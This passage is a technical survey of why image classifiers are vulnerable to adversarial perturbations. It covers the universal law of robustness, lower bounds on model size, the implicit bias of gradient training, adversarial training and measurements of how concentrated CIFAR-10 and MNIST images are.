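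Experiments give some evidence against the cryptographic pattern. In the task with the secret key, an efficient learner stays at chance however many examples it receives, but on CIFAR-10 the extra images that Carmon and colleagues used raised accuracy under attack. That result would still fit a milder kind of hardness, in which each further gain requires far more computation. Networks can fit their training images robustly, but this is little evidence either way, because a learner could also memorise the training set in the cryptographic task.

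### Efficient robust learners for Gaussian data

Recent positive results concern simple distributions. A standard way to learn a half-space from noisy labels is to fit a polynomial to the labels and classify by its sign. The resulting classifier is accurate, but its boundary can pass close to most inputs. For example, if the polynomial is the product of 100 independent standard normal coordinates, half of all inputs lie within 0.009 of the boundary. For a half-space through the origin, only 0.7% of inputs are that close.

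In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) removed this weakness with almost no increase in running time. Their algorithm limits how often random noise may change the polynomial's sign, then corrects the label of any point whose label differs from those of most of its random neighbours. The correction suits half-spaces but can destroy finer structure. If a class occupies a band much thinner than the budget, nearly all the neighbours of its members lie outside the band, and the correction erases the class.

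*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) extended the result to every two-class rule with a small boundary, meaning that for every r, at most a share Kr of Gaussian inputs lie within distance r of it. The paper's learner produces a classifier whose standard risk is within α of the lowest achieved by any such rule, and at most a constant times Kε of inputs lie within the budget ε of the classifier's boundary. When Kε is no larger than about α, the running time is n raised to a power of roughly K²/α². This matches the known statistical-query lower bound for accuracy alone, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so robustness adds almost nothing to the running time.

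Penalising the difference between the polynomial's highest and lowest values within ε of each input would require computing those values, which is NP-hard in general. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable a, and require Q to rise at least as fast in a as it can change in any direction of x. Moving from (x, ε) to (y, 0), with y within ε of x, then cannot raise Q, because the fall in a lowers Q by at least as much as the move in x can raise it. So Q(x, ε) is an upper bound on Q(y, 0) for every such y, and Q(x, −ε) is a lower bound by the same argument. The learner keeps the average gap between the two bounds small, which is a convex constraint and therefore easy to handle. The actual algorithm enforces the condition on Q only approximately and smooths the result. According to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the extra variable.

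"Efficient" is a generous description here. With K = 1 and α = 0.1, the exponent is about 100 before constants and logarithms, and 3,072¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁴⁹. The guarantee also requires Gaussian inputs, and its extension to some related distributions rests on an unproved assumption. The classes of Bubeck and colleagues match many of the averages of Gaussian noise, but their inputs do not fall in the gaps between the two lists of values, where Gaussian inputs often would. The two results are therefore compatible, and a distribution can be hard even when it looks almost Gaussian.

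Lange and colleagues also describe a 2026 method that makes no assumption about the data. Given a classifier that supposedly has few inputs near its boundary, the method either rejects it or returns a similar classifier that is robust at a smaller budget. The budget shrinks by a factor of about √n, which is about 55 for a small colour image, and some loss of that order is unavoidable in this general setting.

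## The case that robust classifiers need far larger models

A learner with enough examples and unlimited computing time can still fail if its network is too small to represent a robust classifier. According to one theorem, fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about as many parameters as the number of training examples multiplied by the input dimension. According to another, there are tasks that a linear classifier solves perfectly, but where robustness on new inputs takes a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the input dimension.

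### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples, each a list of d numbers with a label between −1 and 1 (this section uses n and d in this sense). The labels are noisy, meaning the input does not fully determine them. If the label's variance for a given input is σ² on average, no model can have an average squared error below σ² on new data, though a model can on the training set by fitting the noise.

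The law states that if a model with p parameters gets its training error below σ² by a margin γ, its Lipschitz constant L is at least of order

(γ/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. For example, if the labels are ±1 and a random 10% of them are flipped, σ² is 0.36. A network that fits every label has a margin of 0.36.

A function with Lipschitz constant L that equals 1 at a training input cannot fall to 0 within a distance of 1/L. The inputs here have a typical length of about 1. A model with about n parameters has L of order √d, which guarantees robustness only up to a distance of order 1/√d, or about 0.02 in 3,072 dimensions. Under the law, L can be constant only when p is of order nd. A smooth solution therefore requires d times as many parameters as the n normally needed to solve n equations.

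### Why a small model cannot fit noise smoothly

The proof is simplest when the labels are coin tosses, half of them 1 and half −1, and the model must fit them exactly. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. If the average of f is zero or less, f must exceed its average by at least 1 wherever it equals 1. Isoperimetry makes a smooth function nearly constant, so this rarely happens. For Gaussian inputs the probability is at most

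2·exp(−d/(2L²)),

which is about 4 in 10 million when d is 3,072 and L is 10. If the average is above zero, the same bound applies to the inputs where f equals −1. Either way, half of the training inputs would have to fall in a very unlikely set, so the chance that f fits all the labels is roughly exp(−nd/(4L²)).

A model can represent many functions, and it can fit the data if any one of them does. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, the model's p parameters have at most 2^(32p) possible settings. The chance that at least one smooth function among them fits is at most this number times the chance for a single smooth function, so it is negligible unless p is at least of order nd/L². Rearranging gives the law. For real-valued parameters, Bubeck and Sellke use a fine grid of settings instead. This works if the parameters are not enormous and a small change in them changes the function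 only slightly.

When the labels are only partly random, a model with a training error below σ² must correlate with the random part. A nearly constant function has almost no correlation with noise that averages to zero, so the same count applies.

The law is essentially the best possible. A model can store every training input and label, which takes n(d+1) numbers, and output a sum of smooth bumps, one at each input with the label as its height. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that the bumps at other inputs do not disturb the fit at any given input, and L stays constant.

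A learner can avoid the law by stopping training before the error falls below the noise level. Compressing a large trained network into a small one does not avoid the law, because it also applies to the small network.

### What nd comes to for real datasets

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. This gives only the order of magnitude of the required parameter count, and the hidden constants are large. For a Gaussian dataset of the same size with coin-toss labels, the counting argument above requires about 1.7 million 32-bit parameters for L = 1. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the general law with explicit constants. With these constants, the law implies L > 1 on a dataset of this size only for models with fewer than 586 parameters, though Peter did not try to optimise the constants.

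Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows. Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggest replacing d with an effective dimension, but call the resulting estimates highly speculative. For MNIST, with 60,000 images, they take an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts the requirement at roughly 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. They compare this with experiments in which robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters, then rose to roughly 95% at about 3 × 10⁶.

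For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, which gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The largest robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist because networks were too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's intrinsic dimension. With 14 million images, that gives 5.6 × 10⁸ parameters, which is within the range of those networks. The effective dimension also depends on more than the number of directions in which the data vary, because data on a smaller sphere behave as if they had a higher dimension. The conclusion about ImageNet therefore depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure properly.

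### Networks with unlimited weights

The grid argument fails if weights can be arbitrarily large, because no finite grid covers them all. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law itself can then fail for networks with three layers. Their counterexample divides a sphere in d dimensions into 2^d cells according to the signs of the coordinates. In three dimensions there are 8 cells, so there are 256 ways to label the cells 1 or −1. For every labelling in d dimensions, some function with a Lipschitz constant of order d^1.5 takes the right value on each cell, except in thin gaps at the edges.

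The network contains all of these functions, and a single adjustable number selects one of them. If the training set has at most 2^d/100 random inputs, most of them are alone in their cell, so some value of that number fits at least three quarters of the labels. For the largest such training sets, the law with p = 1 would imply a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with d. The construction packs an extremely long list into one parameter and relies on an activation function that Bubeck and Sellke do not know how to write down.

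Two-layer networks with the usual activation functions do not allow this. Shmalo (2026) proved in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* that, for such a network with m neurons, L is at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the size of the weights. The network has about md parameters, so this is the same rate as before. A smooth fit needs roughly one neuron per training example, and Shmalo gives a network with 2n neurons that achieves it when the inputs are far enough apart.

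The proof covers piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU neuron creates a crease in the network's output along a flat boundary. Once neurons whose creases coincide are merged, all the other neurons are linear near a typical point on any one crease, so the slope jumps there by exactly the weight of the neuron that made the crease. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L lies between −L and L, so the jump is at most 2L. Huge weights therefore either cancel in the merging or make the function steep, and a finite grid is enough again. Smooth activation functions have no creases, and the question is still largely open for them.

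### Less regular data

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, but its bound for arbitrary bounded data, as Peter describes it, is only of order √(n/p). Without the factor d, the bound no longer implies that smooth models need more than about n parameters. A second bound, of order n^(1/d), holds for models of any size, but for CIFAR-10 it is 1.004 before constants, which is no real restriction.

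Peter obtains the same rate, √(nd/p), under several weaker assumptions. One extension covers mixture distributions, which suit image data because each class may form its own cluster. Bubeck and Sellke already allowed mixtures, but their bound depended on the worst cluster, while Peter's depends on the average.

Another theorem covers log-concave distributions, some of which have heavier tails than a Gaussian. It applies only while p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this limit is about 3 million, far below nd. The theorem therefore rules out smooth models with few parameters but does not show that nd parameters are necessary. An earlier argument by Bubeck and Sellke for data with such tails shows only that order n√d parameters are needed.

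Peter's extension to Markov chains, where each input depends on the one before, has an even tighter limit. With 50,000 examples, p times the logarithmic factor can be at most 18, so the theorem does not yet apply to any realistic network trained on that much data.

Making a network larger may also not be enough to make it robust. Peter cites 2023 work by Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli in which one simplified type of network became robust once p reached about nd, while another stayed non-robust at any size.

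### From a steep slope to a vulnerable region

The Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, while robust risk depends on how much probability lies near an error. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that a function can fit noisy labels even if its average squared slope over all inputs is exponentially small. It only needs narrow spikes at the mislabelled training points.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, show how harmless such spikes can be. Their inputs are random points on a unit sphere, and the classifier follows the true rule except in tiny regions around the mislabelled examples. It can fit 1.01^d noisy examples, or about 2 × 10¹³ in 3,072 dimensions, yet its robust risk tends to zero for every budget below ¼. A new input is almost certainly too far from every spike. (The true label in this example is the same for nearly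 all inputs, so the example isolates the effect of noise.)

Label noise creates a large non-robust region when the data are packed closely enough. Suppose N balls of radius ε/2 cover a set that holds a share s of the data, and a share η of training labels are flipped at random. Paleka and Sanyal prove that, with about (8N/(sη))·ln(2N/δ) examples, every classifier that fits all the labels has a robust risk of at least s/4, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. If 20 balls held half of the data and 10% of the labels were wrong, about 21,000 examples would guarantee a robust risk of at least 12.5% with 95% confidence. A larger network would not help if it still fit all the labels, but a classifier that ignored the wrong labels could avoid the problem.

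Covering the whole cube of possible MNIST images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 takes more than 10⁵⁰⁰ balls, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this setting without further structure. Real labelling mistakes also seem fairly harmless. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit human-annotated CIFAR-10 labels, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, while random mistakes at the same rate reduced robustness more.

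A further weakness of the Lipschitz constant for classifiers is that multiplying a network's output by ten also multiplies the constant by ten, without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. If a classifier's training error is well below the lowest error any member of its class has on new data, its stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when p is at least n, under mild conditions. For a finite class of N classifiers, log N replaces p. This version also covers discontinuous classifiers.

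Stability is an average, so the result comes closer to a statement about probability mass. But the average can be high even when a sizeable minority of inputs are vulnerable, and the law is informative only if the data form separate clusters. On a single Gaussian cloud in 3,072 dimensions, with inputs of length about 1, any classifier that gives each label to half the inputs has a stability of at most 0.014. Isoperimetry imposes this limit however many parameters the classifier has. Much higher stability is possible when each class has its own cluster, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to such mixtures.

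More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to the robust generalisation gap, measured here in squared loss. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, an adversary with budget ε can raise its error on any example by at most Lε. Its robust training loss is therefore at most

(√(clean training loss) + Lε)².

A smooth function that fits the noise must have a gap between its robust loss on the training data and its robust loss on new data, because the latter is at least σ². With 10% of ±1 labels flipped, an exact fit and Lε = 0.3, the gap is at least 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. But the same argument gives a gap of at least 0.36 without an adversary. The gap therefore comes from ordinary overfitting to noise and does not explain why robust error on new images is so much higher than clean error.

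### Robust on the training set only

The law concerns training examples with noisy labels. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, instead study noise-free classes at least 2r apart and ask how large a network must be to be robust on new inputs.

Robustness on the training set takes relatively few parameters. For n training examples in d dimensions, order nd non-zero weights, up to logarithmic factors, are provably enough for any budget below r/2. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count all weights, including zeros, and show how the number needed depends on the ratio ρ = ε/r. When ρ is below 1/(5n√d), about √n parameters are enough, the same as for fitting the examples without robustness. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, however, such a budget is less than a ten-millionth of r. At larger budgets, some datasets require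 at least ρ²·min(n − 1, d) neurons in the first layer. With ρ = ½, 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, that is 768 neurons and about 2.4 million weights.

Classifying new inputs robustly can require a far larger model. Li and colleagues place points on a grid with K positions along each of the first d − 1 coordinates, and set the last coordinate slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below ½ for the other. With three dimensions and K = 5, there are 25 points and about 34 million ways to assign them to classes. Whatever the assignment, a classifier that only checks whether the last coordinate is above ½ is perfectly accurate, but an adversary can undo that small shift. A robust classifier must therefore recognise each point's class from its position on the grid.

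Suppose networks of some size could achieve a robust risk of at most 10% for every assignment of labels to the grid points. A single network, larger by only a polynomial factor, could then produce so many labellings of the grid that its VC dimension would be at least 5% of the number of points, K^(d−1). The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the network must be exponentially large. Li and colleagues obtain a lower bound of order (2r)^(−(d−1)/6) parameters. Setting 2r to 0.212, the separation that Yang and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10, gives about 10³⁴⁵ parameters.

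A follow-up, *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), shows that a network of moderate size can be accurate on new clean inputs and robust on its training set, even when a classifier that is robust on new inputs too would need exponential size. For example, the moderate-sized network could give memorised labels in small balls around the training examples and use a fragile rule everywhere else. It would then have the wide robust generalisation gap that adversarial training produces.

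Like the hard tasks in the discussion of computation, the grid combines a fragile cue with a robust signal that has no usable pattern. Most assignments of classes to grid points are random, so a learner would have to see a large share of the points before it could classify the rest. A bigger network would not help without exponentially more data. The theorem proves that a small robust classifier may not exist even when the classes are separated and unperturbed inputs are easy to classify, but it does not show that the classes of real photographs are arranged this way.

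### Which dimension is in the exponent

In the grid construction, the exponent contains d, the full number of input coordinates. If the data lie on a curved surface with only k dimensions, Li and colleagues show that the exponent depends mainly on k. Up to logarithmic factors, a network with

((1 − ρ)r/√d)^(−k′)

parameters is then enough, where k′ is of order k·log d. However, this result counts only perturbations that stay on the surface, and attacks on image classifiers have no such restriction.

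They also prove an exponential lower bound for some classes on such surfaces, of order

(2r√(d/k))^(−k/2).

This expression exceeds 1 only when k is greater than (2r)²d. That threshold is 138 for CIFAR-10, which has a separation of 0.212, and 425 for MNIST, which has 784 coordinates and a separation of 0.737. Li and colleagues, however, cite an intrinsic dimension of about 10 for MNIST. At these separations, the bound does not require a large network for MNIST, nor for CIFAR-10 unless its intrinsic dimension is well above the roughly 40 estimated for ImageNet.

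*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) finds that, for small budgets, the required network size depends on the smoothness of the target function as well as the dimension d. For extremely smooth targets, the required size does not grow with d. A random assignment of classes to grid points is at the opposite extreme, because the class of one point gives no information about the classes of its neighbours.

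## The case that ordinary training leaves removable non-robust regions

Training may not produce a robust classifier even when the network is large enough to represent one. On some data where a robust two-layer network exists, gradient training provably ends at a different network that is just as accurate on clean inputs but easy to attack, and adding neurons does not prevent this. Changing the labels, the initial weights or the training loss can remove some of these non-robust regions.

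### Fragile before training begins

Training starts from random weights, and networks with random weights are already fragile. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves this for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x with d coordinates, there is almost always a perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, that changes the sign of the output. For d = 3,072, ‖x‖/√d is 1.8% of the input's length.

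When the input is scaled to length √d and the weights are random at the usual scale, the contributions to the output largely cancel, so the output has roughly constant size. Its gradient with respect to the input also has roughly constant size. A short move switches off few neurons, so the gradient stays large, and following it soon takes the output past zero.

This result holds for any data, including data for which a robust classifier exists. Later papers covered two-layer networks without the narrowing condition, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a similar claim for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. These results are for random weights, which trained networks don't have, but Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on networks trained to tell even digits from odd ones. For most images, scaled to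 length 28, they found an adversarial example a few units away.

### What training maximises

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can still lower the usual logistic loss by making the outputs larger. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling every parameter quadruples the output without changing any predicted label. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects the classification.

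Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, worked out where that direction ends up under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let θ be the list of all parameters, N the network's output and yᵢ = ±1 the label of training example xᵢ. The direction converges to a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the minimum. Theorists call the tendency toward small parameters an implicit bias because the loss does not explicitly reward them.

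For a linear classifier, the bias towards small parameters favours robustness because it selects the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. In a ReLU network, keeping the parameters small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the training examples. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates this with d training examples, each on its own coordinate axis at distance √d from the origin. Half have the label +1 and half have the label −1.

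One network has a separate neuron for each example xᵢ, which computes ReLU(2xᵢ·x/d − 1) and counts towards that example's label. The neuron outputs 1 on its own example and 0 on all the others. Perturbing another example enough to activate it requires a perturbation of length at least √d/2, so in 3,072 dimensions no perturbation shorter than about 28 changes an example's label.

A second network halves the weights and drops the threshold, so each neuron computes ReLU(xᵢ·x/d). It gives the same outputs on the training examples, but a slight push can now switch on any neuron that is off. An adversary can push an input slightly along all 1,536 axes of the opposite class at once. Each opposing neuron responds weakly, but together they cancel the correct neuron at a perturbation length of only 1.4.

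The training bias favours the second network. A threshold has to be larger than the other weights to have the same effect, because it multiplies a constant 1 while they multiply an input of length 55. If both networks divide their parameters between the layers to minimise squared parameter length, that length is 55 times smaller for the second network.

Vardi and colleagues proved that every stationary point has this weakness when the training examples are nearly orthogonal and both labels are common. With m examples, adding or subtracting a single perturbation of order √(d/m), depending on the label, changes the network's answer on all of them, regardless of the number of neurons. The theorem covers only training inputs, and at most about d/3 of them. Their experiments used up to d^1.5 random examples. At least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest, and one short perturbation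 changed the network's answer on all of those.

### How many small correlations add up

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to new inputs and larger training sets. In their model, the data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster means are nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d, and each input is its cluster's mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate.

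Suppose there are 100 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with exactly orthogonal means, 50 clusters per label and σ = 1. A simple accurate classifier adds up the means μⱼ with their labels yⱼ,

w = (1/d)·Σ yⱼμⱼ,

and classifies x by the sign of w·x. For an input from cluster j, the product is yⱼ plus a little noise, and the classifier is wrong on fewer than 2 in 100 million inputs.

The length of w is √(k/d), or 0.18, so a typical input is only 1/0.18, or 5.5, from the boundary. To reach the boundary, an adversary shifts the input by 0.55 along each of the 100 mean directions. Each shift changes w·x by 0.01, and the changes add up to 1. Because the shifts are perpendicular, their total ℓ2 length is 0.55·√100 = 5.5 instead of 55. A budget of 8 makes 99% of inputs vulnerable.

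A network with one neuron per cluster, each with a threshold halfway between 0 and its response to its cluster's mean, avoids this problem. Small shifts along the other 99 directions leave their neurons off. The adversary has to move the input a distance of about 28 along a single direction to turn off the neuron for its cluster, and at a budget of 20 practically every input is safe.

Frei and colleagues proved that gradient flow, once it fits the training set, converges to a network that is accurate on new inputs but, like the linear rule, sensitive to all k directions at once. A perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the network's output on almost every input. The same perturbation works for every network that gradient flow could converge to, which may help explain why attacks transfer between networks. The result holds for any width, so having as many parameters as the law of robustness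 requires would not prevent it. But the nearest-neighbour rule is robust on the same data if the clusters are tight.

However, the theorem's conditions are demanding. With σ = 1, they require over a million dimensions even for two clusters. In 3,072 dimensions, they allow nine clusters if σ is as small as 1/√d.

### Finite training time and finer labels

Results about the limit of training may not describe networks whose training stops earlier. To get close to the limit, Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran studied how long convergence takes when the limit is robust, in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026). Their network has two neurons and learns from two examples, the numbers −1 and 1, which have opposite labels. The best threshold is 0, and gradient descent converges to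 it.

The threshold is a ratio of two combinations of parameters. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows only logarithmically with training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). If the constant is 1, the threshold is about 0.1 from its ideal position at a training time of 22,000, and about 0.05 from it at 485 million. Training can therefore be biased towards the ideal threshold but approach it too slowly for the bias to be useful.

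The unfavourable bias appears much sooner. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that when gradient descent starts from small weights on data with k clusters in d dimensions, each neuron soon becomes approximately an average of all the cluster means for its label. The network is then accurate but has almost no robust accuracy at budgets of order √(d/k). The proof requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, but the same averaging appeared in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

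They also found a remedy for this model. If the training labels identify the cluster instead of just one of two classes, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single mean. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each class then gives a two-class classifier that is robust at budgets of order √d, the best possible up to a constant. This robustness depends on gradient descent's bias towards such a solution, because a fragile network can fit the finer labels too.

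Li and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. A network trained on the ten original labels withstood attacks on the two-group task better than one trained on the two group labels, and a similar test on MNIST gave the same result. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels and have almost no robust accuracy at the usual budgets. If averaging within classes is the cause, robustness would require even finer labels. Another option is to change the activation function. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data when they use a polynomial version of ReLU instead of the usual one.

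### Directions that the data leave unconstrained

Training can also leave a network vulnerable when the data occupy only some of the directions in input space. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) assume that all inputs lie in a linear subspace. Each gradient step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a linear combination of training inputs, which also lies in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. This part has no effect on clean inputs, but an adversary can exploit it by perturbing an input out of the subspace.

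If a share a of the neurons is active on an input, the slope of the output perpendicular to the subspace is very likely at least

√(aℓ/(2d)).

In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay exactly in a subspace of that size and half of the neurons were active, the output's slope would be at least 0.48. If the slope stayed constant, moving an input of length 55 by about 2 units would be enough to bring an output of 1 to zero.

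A steep slope does not prove that the label changes, because other neurons may switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues' proof that a label-changing perturbation exists requires ℓ to be much larger than the number of neurons, a limitation they attribute to their method. In this example, the theorem would allow no more than eight hidden neurons. The perturbation it guarantees could also be nearly as long as the input.

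This weakness is easy to reduce by starting with smaller weights, which leave less behind in the perpendicular directions. Shrinking their standard deviation from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) brings the slope down to 1/√d or less, about 0.02 here. Regularisation that penalises the squared size of the weights has the same effect, because each step then multiplies the perpendicular part by a factor slightly below 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.0005, reaching the same bound takes about 87,000 steps.

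Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data, but hardly changed it for attacks within the data's own subspace. That fits the cluster results, since the proof of feature averaging already assumes small initial weights. Image networks are also commonly trained with a weight penalty and are still vulnerable, so leftover random weights are probably only a small part of the problem.

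### How far confident answers extend

Real networks do give confident answers far from any photograph. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the inputs to which a network assigns a given class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled such inputs by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. Then they measured how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio

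(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The ratio is 3,072 if the samples vary equally in all 3,072 directions, and 1 if they vary along a single line.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for photographs of a class. An estimate based on nearest-neighbour distances gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Large networks trained to match images with text showed a similar gap, even for a prompt of random letters.

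Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as accuracy under attack rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust network. The confident regions also moved farther from random noise. In one network with 71% accuracy under attack, the ratio for "deer" was only 80, and the samples were recognisable as deer. Samples from high-dimensional regions looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which the confident region is a randomly placed ellipsoid of dimension d in a cube of dimension D. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid's boundary is about

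(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square, so every direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The second term is what remains in the ellipsoid's own directions when the point lies beyond its edge.

In simulations with D = 3,072, the distance fell from about 22 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 7 for full-dimensional ones (squared distances of about 500 and 50). An attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 moves an image by a Euclidean distance of at most about 1.7, so high dimension alone does not bring the ellipsoid within the usual budget.

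In this model, a higher dimension shortens the distance by construction, but Salvatore and colleagues show only a correlation across the 18 networks. The robust networks came from training methods designed to increase robustness, and those methods could have lowered the dimension as a side effect.

The sampling method could also produce part of the correlation. If a confident region lies close to random noise, each sample stays near its starting point and keeps the noise's spread over all 3,072 directions. The short distance would then cause the high measured dimension, rather than the reverse. A confidence threshold of 0.9 also selects unusually extreme inputs for a robust network, because robust networks typically give the right class a probability of only 60% to 70% on photographs, while standard networks often give 95% or more.

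Low dimension is also not necessary for robustness in general. The linear rule for two distant Gaussian classes divides the space into full-dimensional half-spaces and can still be very robust. A better test of causation would reduce the dimension directly, without training on perturbed inputs, and then measure accuracy under attack.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training changes which networks have a low loss. In the 100-cluster example, the averaging rule would no longer fit the training set at a budget of 8, but that alone does not show that gradient descent would find the network with one neuron per cluster.

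For linear classifiers, theorists can prove what adversarial training converges to. An ℓ∞ attack does more damage when the classifier's total absolute weight is larger, as in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, so the adversarial loss penalises reliance on many small correlations. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction with the largest margin after the worst perturbation. An earlier proof required step sizes exponentially small in √d. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a related guarantee for a network that receives labelled examples as part of its input. Under strong assumptions, and for Gaussian classes, gradient flow on the last layer approaches the lowest possible robust risk as the amount of data grows.

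The theory for nonlinear networks depends on artificial data made of patches that contain features and noise. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) uses such data to compare the features that networks learn with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training can discourage the learning of useful features. In the model of *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025), learning a second feature of a class always lowers the clean training error but can raise the robust training error, so adversarial training does not favour learning it.

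*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that networks first learn features shared by several classes and later rely on them less, although these features improve robustness on new inputs. The paper offers this as an explanation for why robust accuracy on new images can fall when adversarial training continues too long. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how a highly robust teacher network can disrupt feature learning in a student network trained on its outputs, and fail to make the student more robust.

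## Are natural images spread out enough for the impossibility theorems to apply?

Measurements on standard image collections suggest that natural images are not spread out enough for the theorems to apply. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that mislabels 5% of images could have a robust risk of only about 6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while the best network of 2021 had a robust risk of 34%. Image classes also fill so little of the input space that the density theorem for error-free classifiers gives no guarantee at realistic budgets. Yet networks became easier to attack when the same pictures had more pixels, as one would expect from the theorems.

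### Searching for an error set that barely grows

The theorem for imperfect classifiers depends on the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of an error set can have,

h(α, ε) = inf { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α },

where α is the standard risk. Anyone who finds a set E that barely grows has also described a classifier with robust risk μ(E_ε), namely the one that is wrong on E and right everywhere else. Every set therefore gives an upper bound on h. A poor search makes robustness look harder than it is, never easier.

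Nobody knows the distribution μ of photographs, so the search for the error set that grows least when expanded has to use a sample. The search is useless if it can choose any subset of that sample. For example, if we draw 30,000 points from a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions and take any 5% of them as the error set, the points are so far apart that expanding the set by one standard deviation reaches no others. The expanded set still seems to have a probability of 5%, but the true minimum is 26%.

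*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by searching only a limited family of sets, then measuring the chosen set and its expansion on held-out images. For ℓ∞ budgets, each set in the family is everything outside T boxes. The algorithm finds the images in the most crowded parts of the dataset, sorts them into T clusters and draws a box around each cluster. The error set is everything more than ε from every box, so its expansion cannot enter the boxes. For ℓ2 budgets, the error set is a union of balls centred on training images. The algorithm adds one ball at a time, always choosing the one whose expansion takes in the fewest new images.

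The estimate provably converges to h as T and the sample size grow together, if the search always finds the best set in the family, which the algorithm does not guarantee. The family can also overfit. With 40 boxes on CIFAR-10, the expanded set contained 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the held-out ones.

They compared their estimates with the robust networks of the time, matching the standard risk approximately:

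| Images | Budget | Network's standard risk | Estimated minimum robust risk | Network's robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
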